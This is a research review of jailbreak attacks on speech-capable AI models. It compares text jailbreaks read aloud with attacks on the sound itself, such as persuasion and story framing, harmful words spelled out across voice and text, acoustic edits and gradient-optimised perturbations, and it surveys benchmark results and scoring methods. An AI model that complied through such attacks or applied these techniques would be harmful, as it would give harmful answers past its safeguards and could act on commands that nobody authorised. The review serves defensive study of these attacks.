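# Text-transferred and audio-originated jailbreaks of speech-capable AI models: what each exploits and how they compare

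## Speech-capable models and the two families of attack

A speech-capable language model accepts spoken input, as voice assistants and the voice modes of chatbots do. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make the model comply anyway. Researchers sort audio jailbreaks into two families. In a text-transferred attack, the attacker writes a jailbreak of the kind long used against text chatbots and has a speech synthesiser read it aloud. In an audio-originated attack, the attacker works on the sound itself, through the voice, the waveform, or the way the request is split between speech and typed text.

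Researchers disagree about which family is more dangerous. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *JALMBench*, a benchmark of twelve models, that audio-originated attacks were generally stronger, while Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Curse* that text-transferred attacks did as well or better on more recent models. Interpreting either result requires knowing how the target models take in sound, what the attacker could do to them, and what the researchers counted as a success.

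### How a model takes in speech

Suppose someone takes two seconds to ask "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" The recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the sound pressure over time. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, it holds 32,000 numbers. The typed question is about seven tokens, the word pieces on which a language model operates. Each design below converts the waveform into something a language model can use.

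The oldest design is the cascaded system, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers it. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes one such system, entered in a shared task on spoken language. The system passes the recogniser's output, labelled as a transcript, to a 7-billion-parameter text model, which never receives the recording. For the Leeds question, the text model gets the same words as if the user had typed them. If the recogniser writes "leads" for "Leeds", the text model cannot check the sound. It also cannot hear whether the speaker was worried, joking or a child. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives sarcasm as a case where tone reverses the meaning of the words. It adds that errors compound along the chain and that each stage adds delay. *Step-Audio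 2 Technical Report* (2025) cites this delay, along with mismatches between the modules, as a reason developers moved to models that take in sound directly.

A model of that sort is a large audio language model. Many of them use a continuous encoder, often one first trained for speech recognition, to turn the waveform into a sequence of vectors. A small network called a projector or adapter then maps each vector into the same space as the language model's text embeddings (the vectors that stand for text tokens). In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) the encoder emits 25 vectors a second, so the Leeds question would become 50 vectors. These sit in the input next to the embeddings of any typed text, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence, without a transcript. The vectors can carry accent, pitch and background noise along with the words, which lets the model respond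 to tone but also gives an attacker something to alter besides the words.

The other common route is a discrete tokeniser, which matches each short stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and passes on that entry's number. GLM-4-Voice, one of the models in JALMBench, uses segments of 0.08 seconds, so the Leeds question becomes 25 audio tokens. *Speech-Omni-Lite* (2026) briefly describes how developers add these tokens to the language model's vocabulary, so that the model predicts text and speech tokens in a single stream. How much of the voice is preserved depends on the codebook. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which stay close to the units of pronunciation and drop much of what identifies the speaker, from audio codec tokens, which come from compression software and keep the acoustic detail. Two people asking about the weather in Leeds would therefore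 look more alike in phonetic tokens than in codec tokens.

An omni-model is trained end to end on text, audio and usually images in one shared representation space. Its front end may use an existing design. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which Chen and colleagues take as their worked example, the input sequence contains a run of placeholder tokens as long as the encoder's output, and the projected audio vectors fill those places. The training distinguishes the model. The developers first freeze the language model and adjust the encoder and projector until sound lands in the same embedding space as text. They then unfreeze the language model and train all the components together on mixed data. If this has worked, the typed and spoken versions of the Leeds question should produce nearly the same internal state by the middle and later layers. According to Chen and colleagues, a cascaded system aligns speech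 with text at the level of tokens, while an omni-model does so at the level of representations. When the system answers aloud, a second module often turns the language model's output into speech tokens and then into a waveform.

These are not sealed categories. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* feeds continuous vectors and discrete tokens to the language model at once.

### Refusal training and why most of it happened on text

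A language model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, in which they train the model on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust it further using ratings of its answers. The model learns a tendency to decline certain requests, but this tendency can have gaps where there were few training examples.

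Speech examples were scarce almost everywhere. Text corpora are far larger than speech corpora, and developers seldom train from scratch. Arora and colleagues note that many spoken language models start from a text model that has already been through post-training. That model has learned to refuse harmful requests before developers add the audio encoder, but the later training does not necessarily extend those refusals to speech. Chen and colleagues define the training loss as the negative log-probability of the correct target text given the mixed text and audio embeddings. This objective addresses safety only if developers include spoken harmful requests in the data, with refusals as their targets.

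So a spoken harmful request triggers a refusal mainly to the extent that its vectors are close to those the typed request would produce. Peng and colleagues call this partial inheritance, and their twelve models on average answered harmful requests with no jailbreak applied somewhat more often when they were spoken than when they were written. The researchers conclude that developers have to build robustness to audio deliberately. That seems right for signal-level tricks, but it leaves open how much aligning speech more closely with text would help on its own, and whether it would help at all against a jailbreak that already works in text.

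### What each family has to preserve

Peng and colleagues divide these attacks into two families by origin. Text-transferred attacks are jailbreak methods built for text models and carried over to audio. Audio-originated attacks are those in which the adversary manipulates the audio directly. Their benchmark includes four of each. The text-transferred attacks are PAP, which phrases the request persuasively; DAN, a role-play template; DI, which nests the request inside fiction; and ICA, which puts examples of compliance before the request. The audio-originated attacks are SSJ, which moves a harmful word from the typed text into speech; AMSE, a set of simple audio edits; BoN, which tries many random edits; and AdvWave, which optimises the input using a model's responses or gradients.

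A text-transferred attack has to keep its meaning when it is converted to speech. Persuasion or a fictional frame works because of how the language model handles certain arguments, so it will work again if the synthesiser and encoder preserve the argument. The voice hardly matters as long as it is clear. Attacks that rely on layout can weaken because speech has no layout. The revised version of *The Alignment Curse* (2026) describes a text jailbreak built around code formatting that became much less effective on most models when a synthesiser read it aloud.

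A purely audio-originated attack exploits how the model processes sound. The words can be those of a plain harmful request, which the model would normally refuse. After the encoder compresses the altered sound, the resulting features must still differ enough from those of the original to avoid a refusal, but be similar enough for the model to recover the request. A person listening might notice an odd accent, some noise, or nothing unusual.

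In a cascaded system, a spoken persuasion jailbreak reaches the language model intact if the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Chen and colleagues treat this as the limiting case in which transfer from text to audio is guaranteed. A manipulated waveform, by contrast, can affect the language model only by changing the words in the transcript.

Some attacks are hard to place in either family. AdvWave is one of them, because the version that JALMBench mainly reports uses a second model to refine the wording of the request.

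### A finer division into four layers

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where they intervene between the spoken request and the model's reasoning.

| Layer | What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The content of what the voice says | Speaking a jailbreak outright; framing the request as a story or dialogue; burying it among harmless material |
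| Acoustic | How a speaker says it | Accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking style; in some studies the language |
| Signal | The waveform, by engineering | Perturbations optimised against a model; ordinary processing such as reverberation, compression or a change of speed |
| Embedding | The model's internal representation of the sound | A search over discrete speech tokens; a shift in the encoder's output |

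The semantic layer corresponds closely to the text-transferred family. The other three layers divide up the audio-originated family, and this division is the main benefit, because that family includes attacks with little in common. Any caller might speak in an angry tone, and the refusal training may have contained few angry speakers. An optimised perturbation does not occur in ordinary speech, and the attacker usually needs a model to compute it against. A developer would defend against these two attacks in different ways. The audio-originated label can also hide differences within one method. AMSE's edits include accent conversion, which is acoustic, as well as noise and changes of speed, which belong to the signal layer. Feng and colleagues make the same split when they test the many-random-edits approach, with one version that varies the speaker and another that varies the waveform.

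The boundaries between the layers are also imprecise. A change of spoken language counts as acoustic even though it replaces every word in the transcript, and the token-search attack in the embedding layer ends by synthesising its tokens back into audio. The scheme classifies attacks by where the attacker intervenes, which is a good guide to the weakness exploited but doesn't prove it.

### What the attacker can reach

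Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and gradients and can use them to calculate which changes to the input make a refusal less likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a commercial service. Chen and colleagues assume black-box access throughout. Peng and colleagues report the black-box version of AdvWave in their main results because it performed better than the white-box version, which they put in an appendix.

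The revised *Alignment Curse* also emphasizes a second condition, which is whether the attacker has text access as well as audio. Someone talking to a smart speaker usually has only audio access. Some attacks that are treated as audio attacks don't work under this stricter condition. SSJ, for example, needs a typed instruction alongside the speech, and an attacker who can type could use an ordinary text jailbreak instead. Text-transferred attacks often need text access during development, because the attacker refines the wording by trial and error in text. An attacker with audio-only access to the target can do this on a surrogate model that accepts text, then play a recording of the finished jailbreak to the target.

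In most of this research the attacker is the user, who wants a harmful answer and uploads a clean file to get it. The attacker can also be a third party whose sound reaches the microphone of somebody else's assistant, perhaps from a video playing in the room, and in that case the user is the victim. A third party has audio-only access, may never hear the reply, and has to get the sound through loudspeaker, air and microphone without alarming the person present. Feng and colleagues review some work on such attacks, including instructions inserted into the middle of a harmless conversation and perturbations made to withstand physical playback. They note that a jailbroken assistant with tools could trigger commands that nobody authorised. They acknowledge that their own experiments leave out playback over the air, and success rates from uploaded files are little guide to how well an attack would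 work that way.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an unsafe answer. The unit is the request, and this matters once an attack gets several tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study of text models, write the usual definition as

rate = (1/n) × (number of requests i for which some attempt t ≤ K passes the evaluator),

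where n is the number of requests and K the attempt budget, the most responses an attack may draw on one request before it counts as failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 per cent and a budget of 90, that comes to about 60 per cent. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 can therefore look formidable, and two rates with different budgets are not on the same scale.

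Testing an attack also requires a way to decide whether an answer is unsafe. One option is a judge model, a language model that reads the answer and rates it. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as success, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 180 samples. Agreement was close (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), and the false-positive rate was 1.7 per cent.

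Refusal-keyword matching takes fewer resources. A program searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none, so it can count useless answers as successes. Suppose a tester asks how to break into a neighbour's locked shed, and the model replies, "Of course, glad to help! Sheds come in many sizes, and people keep all sorts of things in them." The program records a successful jailbreak because the reply contains no refusal, even though it doesn't explain how to break in. If a test of ten requests drew three refusals, six replies of this kind and one set of real instructions, keyword matching would give a success rate of 70 per cent, while a competent judge would give 10 per cent.

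The StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised for this problem, grades how much an answer would help the person asking. An evaluator model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

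The chatter about sheds gets the lowest rating on both counts and scores 0, the same as a refusal. An answer rated 4 and 4 scores 0.75. If that is the only real answer among the ten, the mean score for the test is 0.075. A mean StrongREJECT score therefore measures something different from an attack success rate, even when both are given as numbers between 0 and 1. A mean of 0.6 could come from six perfect answers in ten or from ten middling ones.

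Souly and colleagues found the same problem as in the invented case when they tested real data. Five people labeled each of 1,361 responses, and string matching overstated success by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.012 for the researchers' own rubric. String matching also ranked the 17 jailbreaks in an order that correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.394, which is a more serious problem for anyone comparing attacks. The researchers suggest this is partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the most evasive attacks can produce the least useful answers.

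Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap on three small text models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time by keyword matching, but only 2.7 per cent when success required a score above 0.5 under StrongREJECT criteria. They had not validated their particular evaluator, and they note that disagreement alone does not show which measure is wrong. But they also read a set of the answers, and for one model, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Speech probably adds another way for keyword matching to go wrong, since a model that mishears a harmful request and answers a different question has not refused, and so is counted as jailbroken.

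The last measure, the benign refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. It matters because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Feng and colleagues report this rate for every defence they test. Even with no defence added, their ten open models refused an average of 17.1 per cent of harmless spoken requests.

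## Studies of text jailbreaks spoken aloud

A text-transferred attack exploits the language model behind the encoder. Training teaches that model to stay in a role, continue a story and go along with a reasonable-sounding argument. Jailbreaks built from persuasion, fiction or role-play use those habits to counter the model's tendency to refuse, whether the prompt is written or spoken. It is still unclear how much of a given jailbreak reaches the model after a synthesiser reads it aloud, and the first tests were discouraging for attackers.

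### GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o when its voice mode was available only in the ChatGPT phone app. They played synthetic speech from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone in a quiet room. They used 30 requests, five from each of six categories that OpenAI prohibits, and two of the researchers judged the answers by hand.

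Plain harmful requests succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time. The team then took the five internet jailbreak prompts that had worked best against the text versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the synthesiser read these aloud with the requests, the success rate fell to 3.3 per cent, or 5 answers in 150.

The model gave a short refusal to most of these prompts even when the researchers attached them to a harmless question, such as the sum of one and one. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had a safeguard that recognised known jailbreaks. The prompts were also very long for speech, averaging 422 words and 171 seconds. The app sometimes mistook a pause between sentences for the end of the user's turn and started to reply before the harmful question had arrived. Neither problem is much evidence about whether spoken persuasion works, because the first affects well-known wording and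 the second affects live conversation, where an attacker cannot submit a finished recording all at once.

The team's own attack avoided both problems by being new and short. It tells the model a story with a setting, a character for the model to play, and the harmful request restated as part of the plot. The stories averaged 25 words and eight seconds of audio, and the three versions of the attack succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time. One version succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time in both English and Chinese.

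Shen and colleagues also tested that version with parts removed, which gives the study's best evidence of why it worked. Without the part of the setting that presents the fiction as harmless, the success rate dropped from 73.3 to 53.3 per cent. Without the character, it was 46.7 per cent. The restated request alone succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the plain question. With only 30 requests, each answer changes the rate by 3.3 points, so the order of the two middle figures means little. The overall fall is large, however, and the researchers changed only the words.

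It is less clear what kind of system they were testing. They describe GPT-4o as a model that takes in sound directly. But three different synthetic voices gave identical success rates on plain requests in every category, which would also be expected if the app had been passing the model a transcript. If so, the experiment tested how the model responds to text jailbreaks after they have been spoken and transcribed.

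*The Alignment Curse* tried the three stories on a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model, using 100 requests from a standard set. The mean StrongREJECT score was 0.06, against 0.04 for plain spoken requests. The stories' average over five omni-models was 0.24. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, keyword matching counted every request as a success, but the mean StrongREJECT score was only 0.36, so the model often complied without supplying much harmful content. Part of the drop from the 2024 results comes from the different requests and scoring. Still, GPT-4o's score was barely above the baseline for plain requests, which suggests that these stories no longer have much effect on it, whether because OpenAI trained against them or because the newer model is harder to jailbreak in general.

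### What speech keeps and what it loses

The same paper includes a cleaner test of how speech affects a jailbreak. The researchers scored several jailbreaks as typed text, then had a synthesiser read the same prompts to the same models. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores for two of them: PAP, the persuasion method that JALMBench also uses, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another task, such as editing program code.

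| Model | PAP, typed | PAP, spoken | ReNeLLM, typed | ReNeLLM, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Persuasive prompts were almost as effective spoken as written on four of the five models. They are ordinary prose, so a listener can follow them without seeing the text. On the fifth model, InteractiveOmni, the score fell by more than half for both methods, and the researchers connect this to a gap between the model's internal states for speech and for text.

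ReNeLLM lost more on every model except InteractiveOmni, where the two drops were about the same size. In the code-editing version, the model relies on brackets, hash signs and line breaks to recognise code and find the part to complete. A synthesiser may skip these marks or read out their names. A code comment can then sound like conversation, and the model may paraphrase or explain instead of writing the code. The drop was much smaller on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio, the most capable models in the set. The researchers suggest that these models understood audio well enough to recover the meaning of the prompt anyway. If so, poorly rendered speech will offer less protection against such prompts as models improve.

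Jailbreaks written in ordinary prose can also become less effective when spoken. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that searches for jailbreak strategies and writes them up as scenarios, scored lower in speech than in text on all five models, and its average fell from 0.87 to 0.61. Length may be part of the reason, since its sample prompt in the paper is three paragraphs long and the persuasion sample is one, but that is a guess.

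Jailbreaks that use meaningless strings should, in principle, work worst when spoken aloud. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a text model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely when added to a request. The string need not contain real words. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had a synthesiser read such strings aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe them. About 7 per cent of each string was punctuation, which the synthesiser could not pronounce, and the recogniser's word error rate on the rest averaged 49 per cent. A cascaded system therefore passes its text model something quite different from what the attacker computed. An end-to-end model does not need to transcribe the speech, and the strings worked somewhat better there, although the gain was still small.

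### Long prompts and a negative result

Chen, Song and colleagues included GCG in a broader test, which they ran to justify designing a new attack on the sound itself. They conclude that text jailbreaks do not carry over easily to end-to-end audio models through speech synthesis. This is the most direct evidence against the effectiveness of text-transferred jailbreaks from the two years between Shen and colleagues' tests and the latest omni-model results.

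The researchers used 50 harmful requests and five attacks: GCG, DeepInception (the nested fiction that JALMBench calls DI), DAN, in-context examples, and translation of the request into another language. None was a persuasion attack. They tested one cascaded system, FunAudioLLM, and three end-to-end models from 2023 and 2024: Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT. On the end-to-end models, the attacks succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time on average when spoken and 42.7 per cent when delivered as text. Except for GCG, the spoken jailbreaks generally succeeded less often than the plain requests.

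The main obstacle was length, because all four attacks that depend on meaning were too long for the models to process. The recordings averaged 41 seconds for DeepInception, 56 for DAN, 57 for in-context examples and 136 for the translated prompts. Many audio models use an encoder with a fixed maximum input, which is 30 seconds for OpenAI's Whisper. SpeechGPT, which turns sound into discrete tokens, has a limit of 512 tokens, but even the shortest of these attacks took more than 1,100. The recordings needed eight to ten times as many tokens as the same prompts as text.

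Given an in-context jailbreak, Qwen2-Audio answered the example question and ignored the attacker's real question, which came after it. Adding examples usually strengthens this kind of attack in text, but in speech each one pushes the real request further back.

Two details of the design support length as the explanation. First, Chen, Song and colleagues tried each prompt ten times and counted a success if any attempt worked. Repetition would have helped if the jailbreaks had been reaching the models whole and failing by chance, but it can't overcome a fixed input limit. Second, the four attacks remained effective on FunAudioLLM, which transcribes the speech first. The synthesiser had evidently kept the words intact, and the problem arose when an end-to-end model had to process the audio directly.

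So the 9.1 per cent figure applies to long prompts on three early models and does not conflict with the high scores for spoken persuasion on omni-models. The persuasion prompts weren't especially short either. The sample printed in *The Alignment Curse* has roughly 110 words and would last about 45 seconds at the speaking rate of Shen and colleagues' recordings. An encoder with a 30-second limit would have cut it off. The newer models presumably accept longer recordings, which removes this accidental defence.

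### Spoken stories and staged conversations

Newer studies have tested fictional framing again, with better controls than the first study had. Feng and colleagues tested three ways of changing the wording of spoken requests, using ten open models as targets. A language model rewrote each of 100 harmful requests, the speech synthesiser Qwen3-TTS read the result aloud, and the target received only the audio. Plain requests succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time. Speaking a jailbreak outright raised the rate to 17.6 per cent, burying the request among harmless material raised it to 16.5 per cent, and putting the request in a story or role-play raised it to 37.6 per cent.

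The models, requests and synthesiser were the same throughout, so the framing probably caused the difference. The result also fits what Shen and colleagues saw when they removed parts of their stories. However, the result is an average over ten models, and most requests still failed.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.26 per cent success against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an older model by then. The researchers place the forbidden request inside a narrative and have it read by a speech synthesiser that follows instructions about delivery. They say the attack does far better than text-only baselines, and they credit both the structure of the story and the way the voice performs it. The attack is therefore a hybrid of text-transferred and audio-originated jailbreaks, and the figure does not show how well the story would do in a flat voice.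 For that reason, and because the targets differ, the result is not comparable with Feng and colleagues' 37.6 per cent.

Speech also lets an attacker stage a conversation between several people. In an attack devised by Yang and colleagues, two synthetic speakers hold a short exchange, with the harmful content spread across their turns. The attacker adds a typed instruction telling the model what to do with the audio. In *The Alignment Curse*, this attack had a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.62 over five omni-models. It scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on the four open models but 0.28 on GPT-4o-audio.

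Like SSJ, the attack is therefore no use to someone with audio-only access, and an attacker who can type would do better with a typed persuasive jailbreak, which averaged 0.82 on the same models. The staged conversation still helps explain the weakness it exploits. No single speaker has to make the whole request, and the model must piece it together from the conversation. Refusal training that mostly pairs one user's request with one answer may not prepare a model well for that.

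### The choice of synthetic voice

Almost all of these studies use synthetic speech, which lets researchers produce thousands of recordings cheaply and play identical audio to different models. Shen and colleagues also wanted to avoid bias from individual speakers' quirks. If a spoken jailbreak needs only a clear voice, the choice of synthesiser should make little difference.

The evidence for this is limited. Shen and colleagues got identical results from three voices, but all three came from one company's synthesiser and spoke plain requests, not jailbreaks. *The Alignment Curse* varied the tone, speed and synthesiser for spoken persuasion prompts, but measured how far the model's internal states moved from those for text. The gap could stay small across all these variations, which makes a large change in success less likely but does not test for one. JALMBench contains material for a wider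 check, because Peng and colleagues generated versions of their harmful requests with three speech-synthesis methods, three accents, two gendered voices and nine languages.

Synthesis may also affect the outcome even when only the words matter. Chen, Song and colleagues found that spoken requests to the cascaded FunAudioLLM succeeded more often than the same requests typed. They suggest that small errors in synthesis and recognition altered the transcript enough to disturb the text model's refusals. If so, a less accurate synthesiser could help an attacker a little with plain requests but spoil a jailbreak that depends on exact wording. The effect isn't general, since spoken requests to SpeechGPT did worse than typed ones.

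### What a study of one attack can establish

Even a small experiment can show that a weakness exists if the attack succeeds. Using thirty requests, Shen and colleagues showed that a short story could get ChatGPT's voice mode to comply with requests it otherwise refused. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a blocklist, a pause in the speech or an encoder that processes only the first 30 seconds of audio.

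These studies are much weaker evidence about which family is stronger. Both Shen and colleagues and Chen, Song and colleagues used existing text jailbreaks as the baseline for a new attack of their own. Shen and colleagues used five famous prompts that OpenAI had probably seen, and most of Chen, Song and colleagues' recordings were too long for the target models. Researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to spend weeks strengthening the baseline. The studies also used different requests, judges and attempt budgets, so a success rate of 77.8 per cent in one paper cannot be compared directly with 9.1 per cent in another. Ranking the two families would require testing both on the same models and requests, with the same judge and serious effort put into each.

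## Studies of attacks that begin with the sound

An audio-originated attack can keep the wording of a harmful request unchanged, because the same sentence can be recorded in a practically unlimited number of ways. Pitch, timing, loudness and room noise all vary continuously, whereas typed text changes by whole letters or words. Refusal training that consists mostly of text covers almost none of this variation, and developers who add spoken examples can include only a few voices and recording conditions. The encoder adds little protection, since training for speech recognition rewards an accurate transcript whatever the speaker is asking for.

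In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced this variation through three models. They altered recordings of harmful questions, for example by changing the speed or adding noise, and plotted the encoder's output for each one on a two-dimensional map. Recordings with the same edit clustered together even when they contained different questions. By the eighth layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, the recordings clustered by meaning instead, and by layer 31 the edited recordings lay close to the originals. Single edits also did little to weaken that model's refusals. These results suggest that an edit may work if its traces survive into the layers that determine whether the model refuses, though distances on such maps can be misleading and three models are a small sample.

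### Ordinary edits

Cheng and colleagues also ran the clearest test of simple edits, since each of their main results comes from one recording and one answer per question. They used Google's speech synthesiser to record 4,700 questions, 2,497 of them openly harmful and the rest implicitly harmful, then made 20 edited versions of each recording. Some edits changed the speed, pitch, intonation or loudness, others added background noise, and a few imitated a celebrity's voice or added a laugh or a scream. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged it as harmful. The length rule excludes replies that agree to help and then stop.

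The table shows how far single edits moved the success rate on the openly harmful questions, for six of the nine models.

| Model | No edit | Largest rise (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 28.6, machine noise | 22.9, faster speech |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 21.4, louder emphasis | 27.6, altered intonation |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | 7.9, higher pitch | 8.1, a scream |
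| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 1.1, faster speech | 7.7, crowd noise |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 0.2, faster speech | 13.6, higher pitch |
| GPT-4o-Audio (fewer questions) | 0.7% | 1.5, several edits | 0.4, a laugh or scream |

An edit can apparently raise the success rate by moving the recording away from anything in the refusal training, or lower it by making the speech harder to understand, since a model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a question it has misheard. Raising the pitch lowered the success rate on SpeechGPT from 14.1 per cent to 0.5, which looks more like a failure of comprehension than a gain in safety. The net effect differs even between two sizes of one model. Faster speech raised the success rate on SALMONN-7B by 14.3 points and lowered it on SALMONN-13B by 22.9. The edits mattered less on the questions with implied harm, where the largest rise was 9.2 points.

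No single edit generally stops models from refusing, but an attacker who can choose among edits does much better. For a smaller set of questions, Cheng and colleagues combined several types of edit and let the attacker try different versions. The success rate rose from 13.3 to 48.8 per cent on Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6 to 85.1 per cent on SALMONN-7B and from 0.7 to 8.4 per cent on GPT-4o-Audio. Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts alone. But 19 of the 20 single edits had made Qwen2-Audio less likely to comply with openly harmful questions. The most likely explanation is that different edits let different questions through, so an attacker with several tries succeeds on any question that at least one of them lets through.

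### Perturbations computed against a model

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how to edit the recording instead of guessing. The attacker picks an answer that the model should not give, often just an opening that agrees to help, and computes the loss, which measures how unlikely that answer is given the recording. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly increasing each number in the waveform would make the answer more or less likely. The attacker changes the waveform slightly to make the answer more likely, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

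Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, write the goal as

minimise L(M(a′, t), r), subject to S(a, a′) ≥ s,

where a is the original recording, a′ the altered one, t a typed instruction and r the wanted answer. M is the model and L the loss. S measures how inconspicuous the alteration is, and s is the lowest value the attacker will accept. Computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer of M, which is why the method usually needs the weights.

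Models that use discrete audio tokens are harder to attack with gradient-based methods. A very small change in the sound normally leaves the nearest codebook entry, and so the token, the same. The loss then doesn't change either, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. Kang and colleagues therefore search in two steps, first for a sequence of audio tokens that draws out the wanted answer, and then for a waveform that the encoder converts into those tokens. Attacks on models that pass continuous vectors to the language model don't need to split the search this way.

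They also found that a fixed target such as "Sure!" worked less well than one fitted to the model. To fit the target, they asked each model a harmless version of the request and copied the pattern of its reply.

The tests used 520 spoken requests and three open models from 2023 and 2024. As scored by a judge model, the attack succeeded 88.4 per cent of the time on Qwen2-Audio, 75.1 per cent on LLaMA-Omni and 60.3 per cent on the token-based SpeechGPT. It averaged 74.6 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for plain harmful requests and 32.2 per cent for AutoDAN, the most successful of three text jailbreaks that the researchers converted to synthetic speech. AutoDAN's results varied widely by model, with a success rate of 72.3 per cent on Qwen2-Audio and 0.1 per cent on SpeechGPT.

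Peng and colleagues later ran the white-box attack on the same three models and got an average of 81.2 per cent. They did not require the alteration to be inconspicuous, which makes the attacker's task easier. Even so, it is reassuring that a second team got a similar result, since most figures in this field come only from the people who devised the attack.

Kang and colleagues met that requirement by adding the perturbation after the speech and shaping it to resemble an everyday noise, such as a car horn. The disguise matters mainly to an attacker who plays the sound near someone else's device. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins have reported that optimised audio can carry linguistic features that listeners do not notice.

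A perturbation is fitted to the model it was computed on, and recordings optimised on SpeechGPT did poorly against GPT-4o's speech interface. For GPT-4o, Kang and colleagues therefore used a different method, also called AdvWave. A language model rewrites the request using persuasion and role-play, a synthesiser reads it aloud, a judge model scores the answer, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 queries. On a second set of requests, this succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for plain requests. The method changes the sound only by changing the words, so it is a text-transferred attack, and only AdvWave's white-box results are evidence about optimised sound.

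### Requests divided between speech and text

In SSJ, which Hao Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the typed request omits the harmful word and a voice spells it out letter by letter. The model has to combine the two before there is anything to refuse. Refusal training that presents a whole request in one channel gives the model little practice at this, and a filter that checks only one channel would check only part of the request.

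In JALMBench, the average success rate of SSJ was 45.4 per cent, but rates for the twelve models ranged from 0.8 to 93.9 per cent. The three models that use discrete audio tokens (SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice) had the lowest rates, all under 6 per cent. They answered plain spoken requests far more often, so their low rates probably reflect a failure to put the word back together rather than better safety training. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate, complying with 93.9 per cent of requests under SSJ but only 5.7 per cent of plain requests. Part of this increase may come from the typed instructions that accompany the audio. Peng and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not report results for the same instructions with the whole request typed out.

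In *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), SSJ succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time on average across four models. On Qwen2-Audio it succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent in JALMBench. On average 57.5 per cent of the replies contained no refusal phrase, but according to Li and colleagues the models tended to repeat the spelled-out prompt instead of answering it. The *StyleBreak* classifier counted only direct answers to harmful requests, while Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o's safety ratings. The two studies also used different requests and probably differed in details of the implementation. Because their results for the same model differ ninefold, no single figure is a reliable measure of SSJ's strength.

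Typed text also plays a smaller part in other audio attacks. Kang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe pairing audio that contains a question with a short typed instruction to answer it. The instruction is harmless, so these attacks don't depend on dividing the content between text and audio, but they do assume that the attacker can enter text as well as audio.

### Emotion, age and gender

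If a model's refusal training contained mostly calm adult voices, the model might respond differently to angry, sad or nervous speakers, or to speakers of other ages. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox with seven emotions, five age groups and two genders, which gives 70 possible styles. A speech synthesiser copied each style from short reference recordings.

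In the part of the study that kept the wording fixed, an emotional voice raised the success rate by 9.1 points on average. The success rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones, with the same order on all four models. The researchers conclude that models are more robust to higher-pitched voices. It's also possible that the models understood the children's voices less well, which would lower the success rate for a reason unrelated to refusal.

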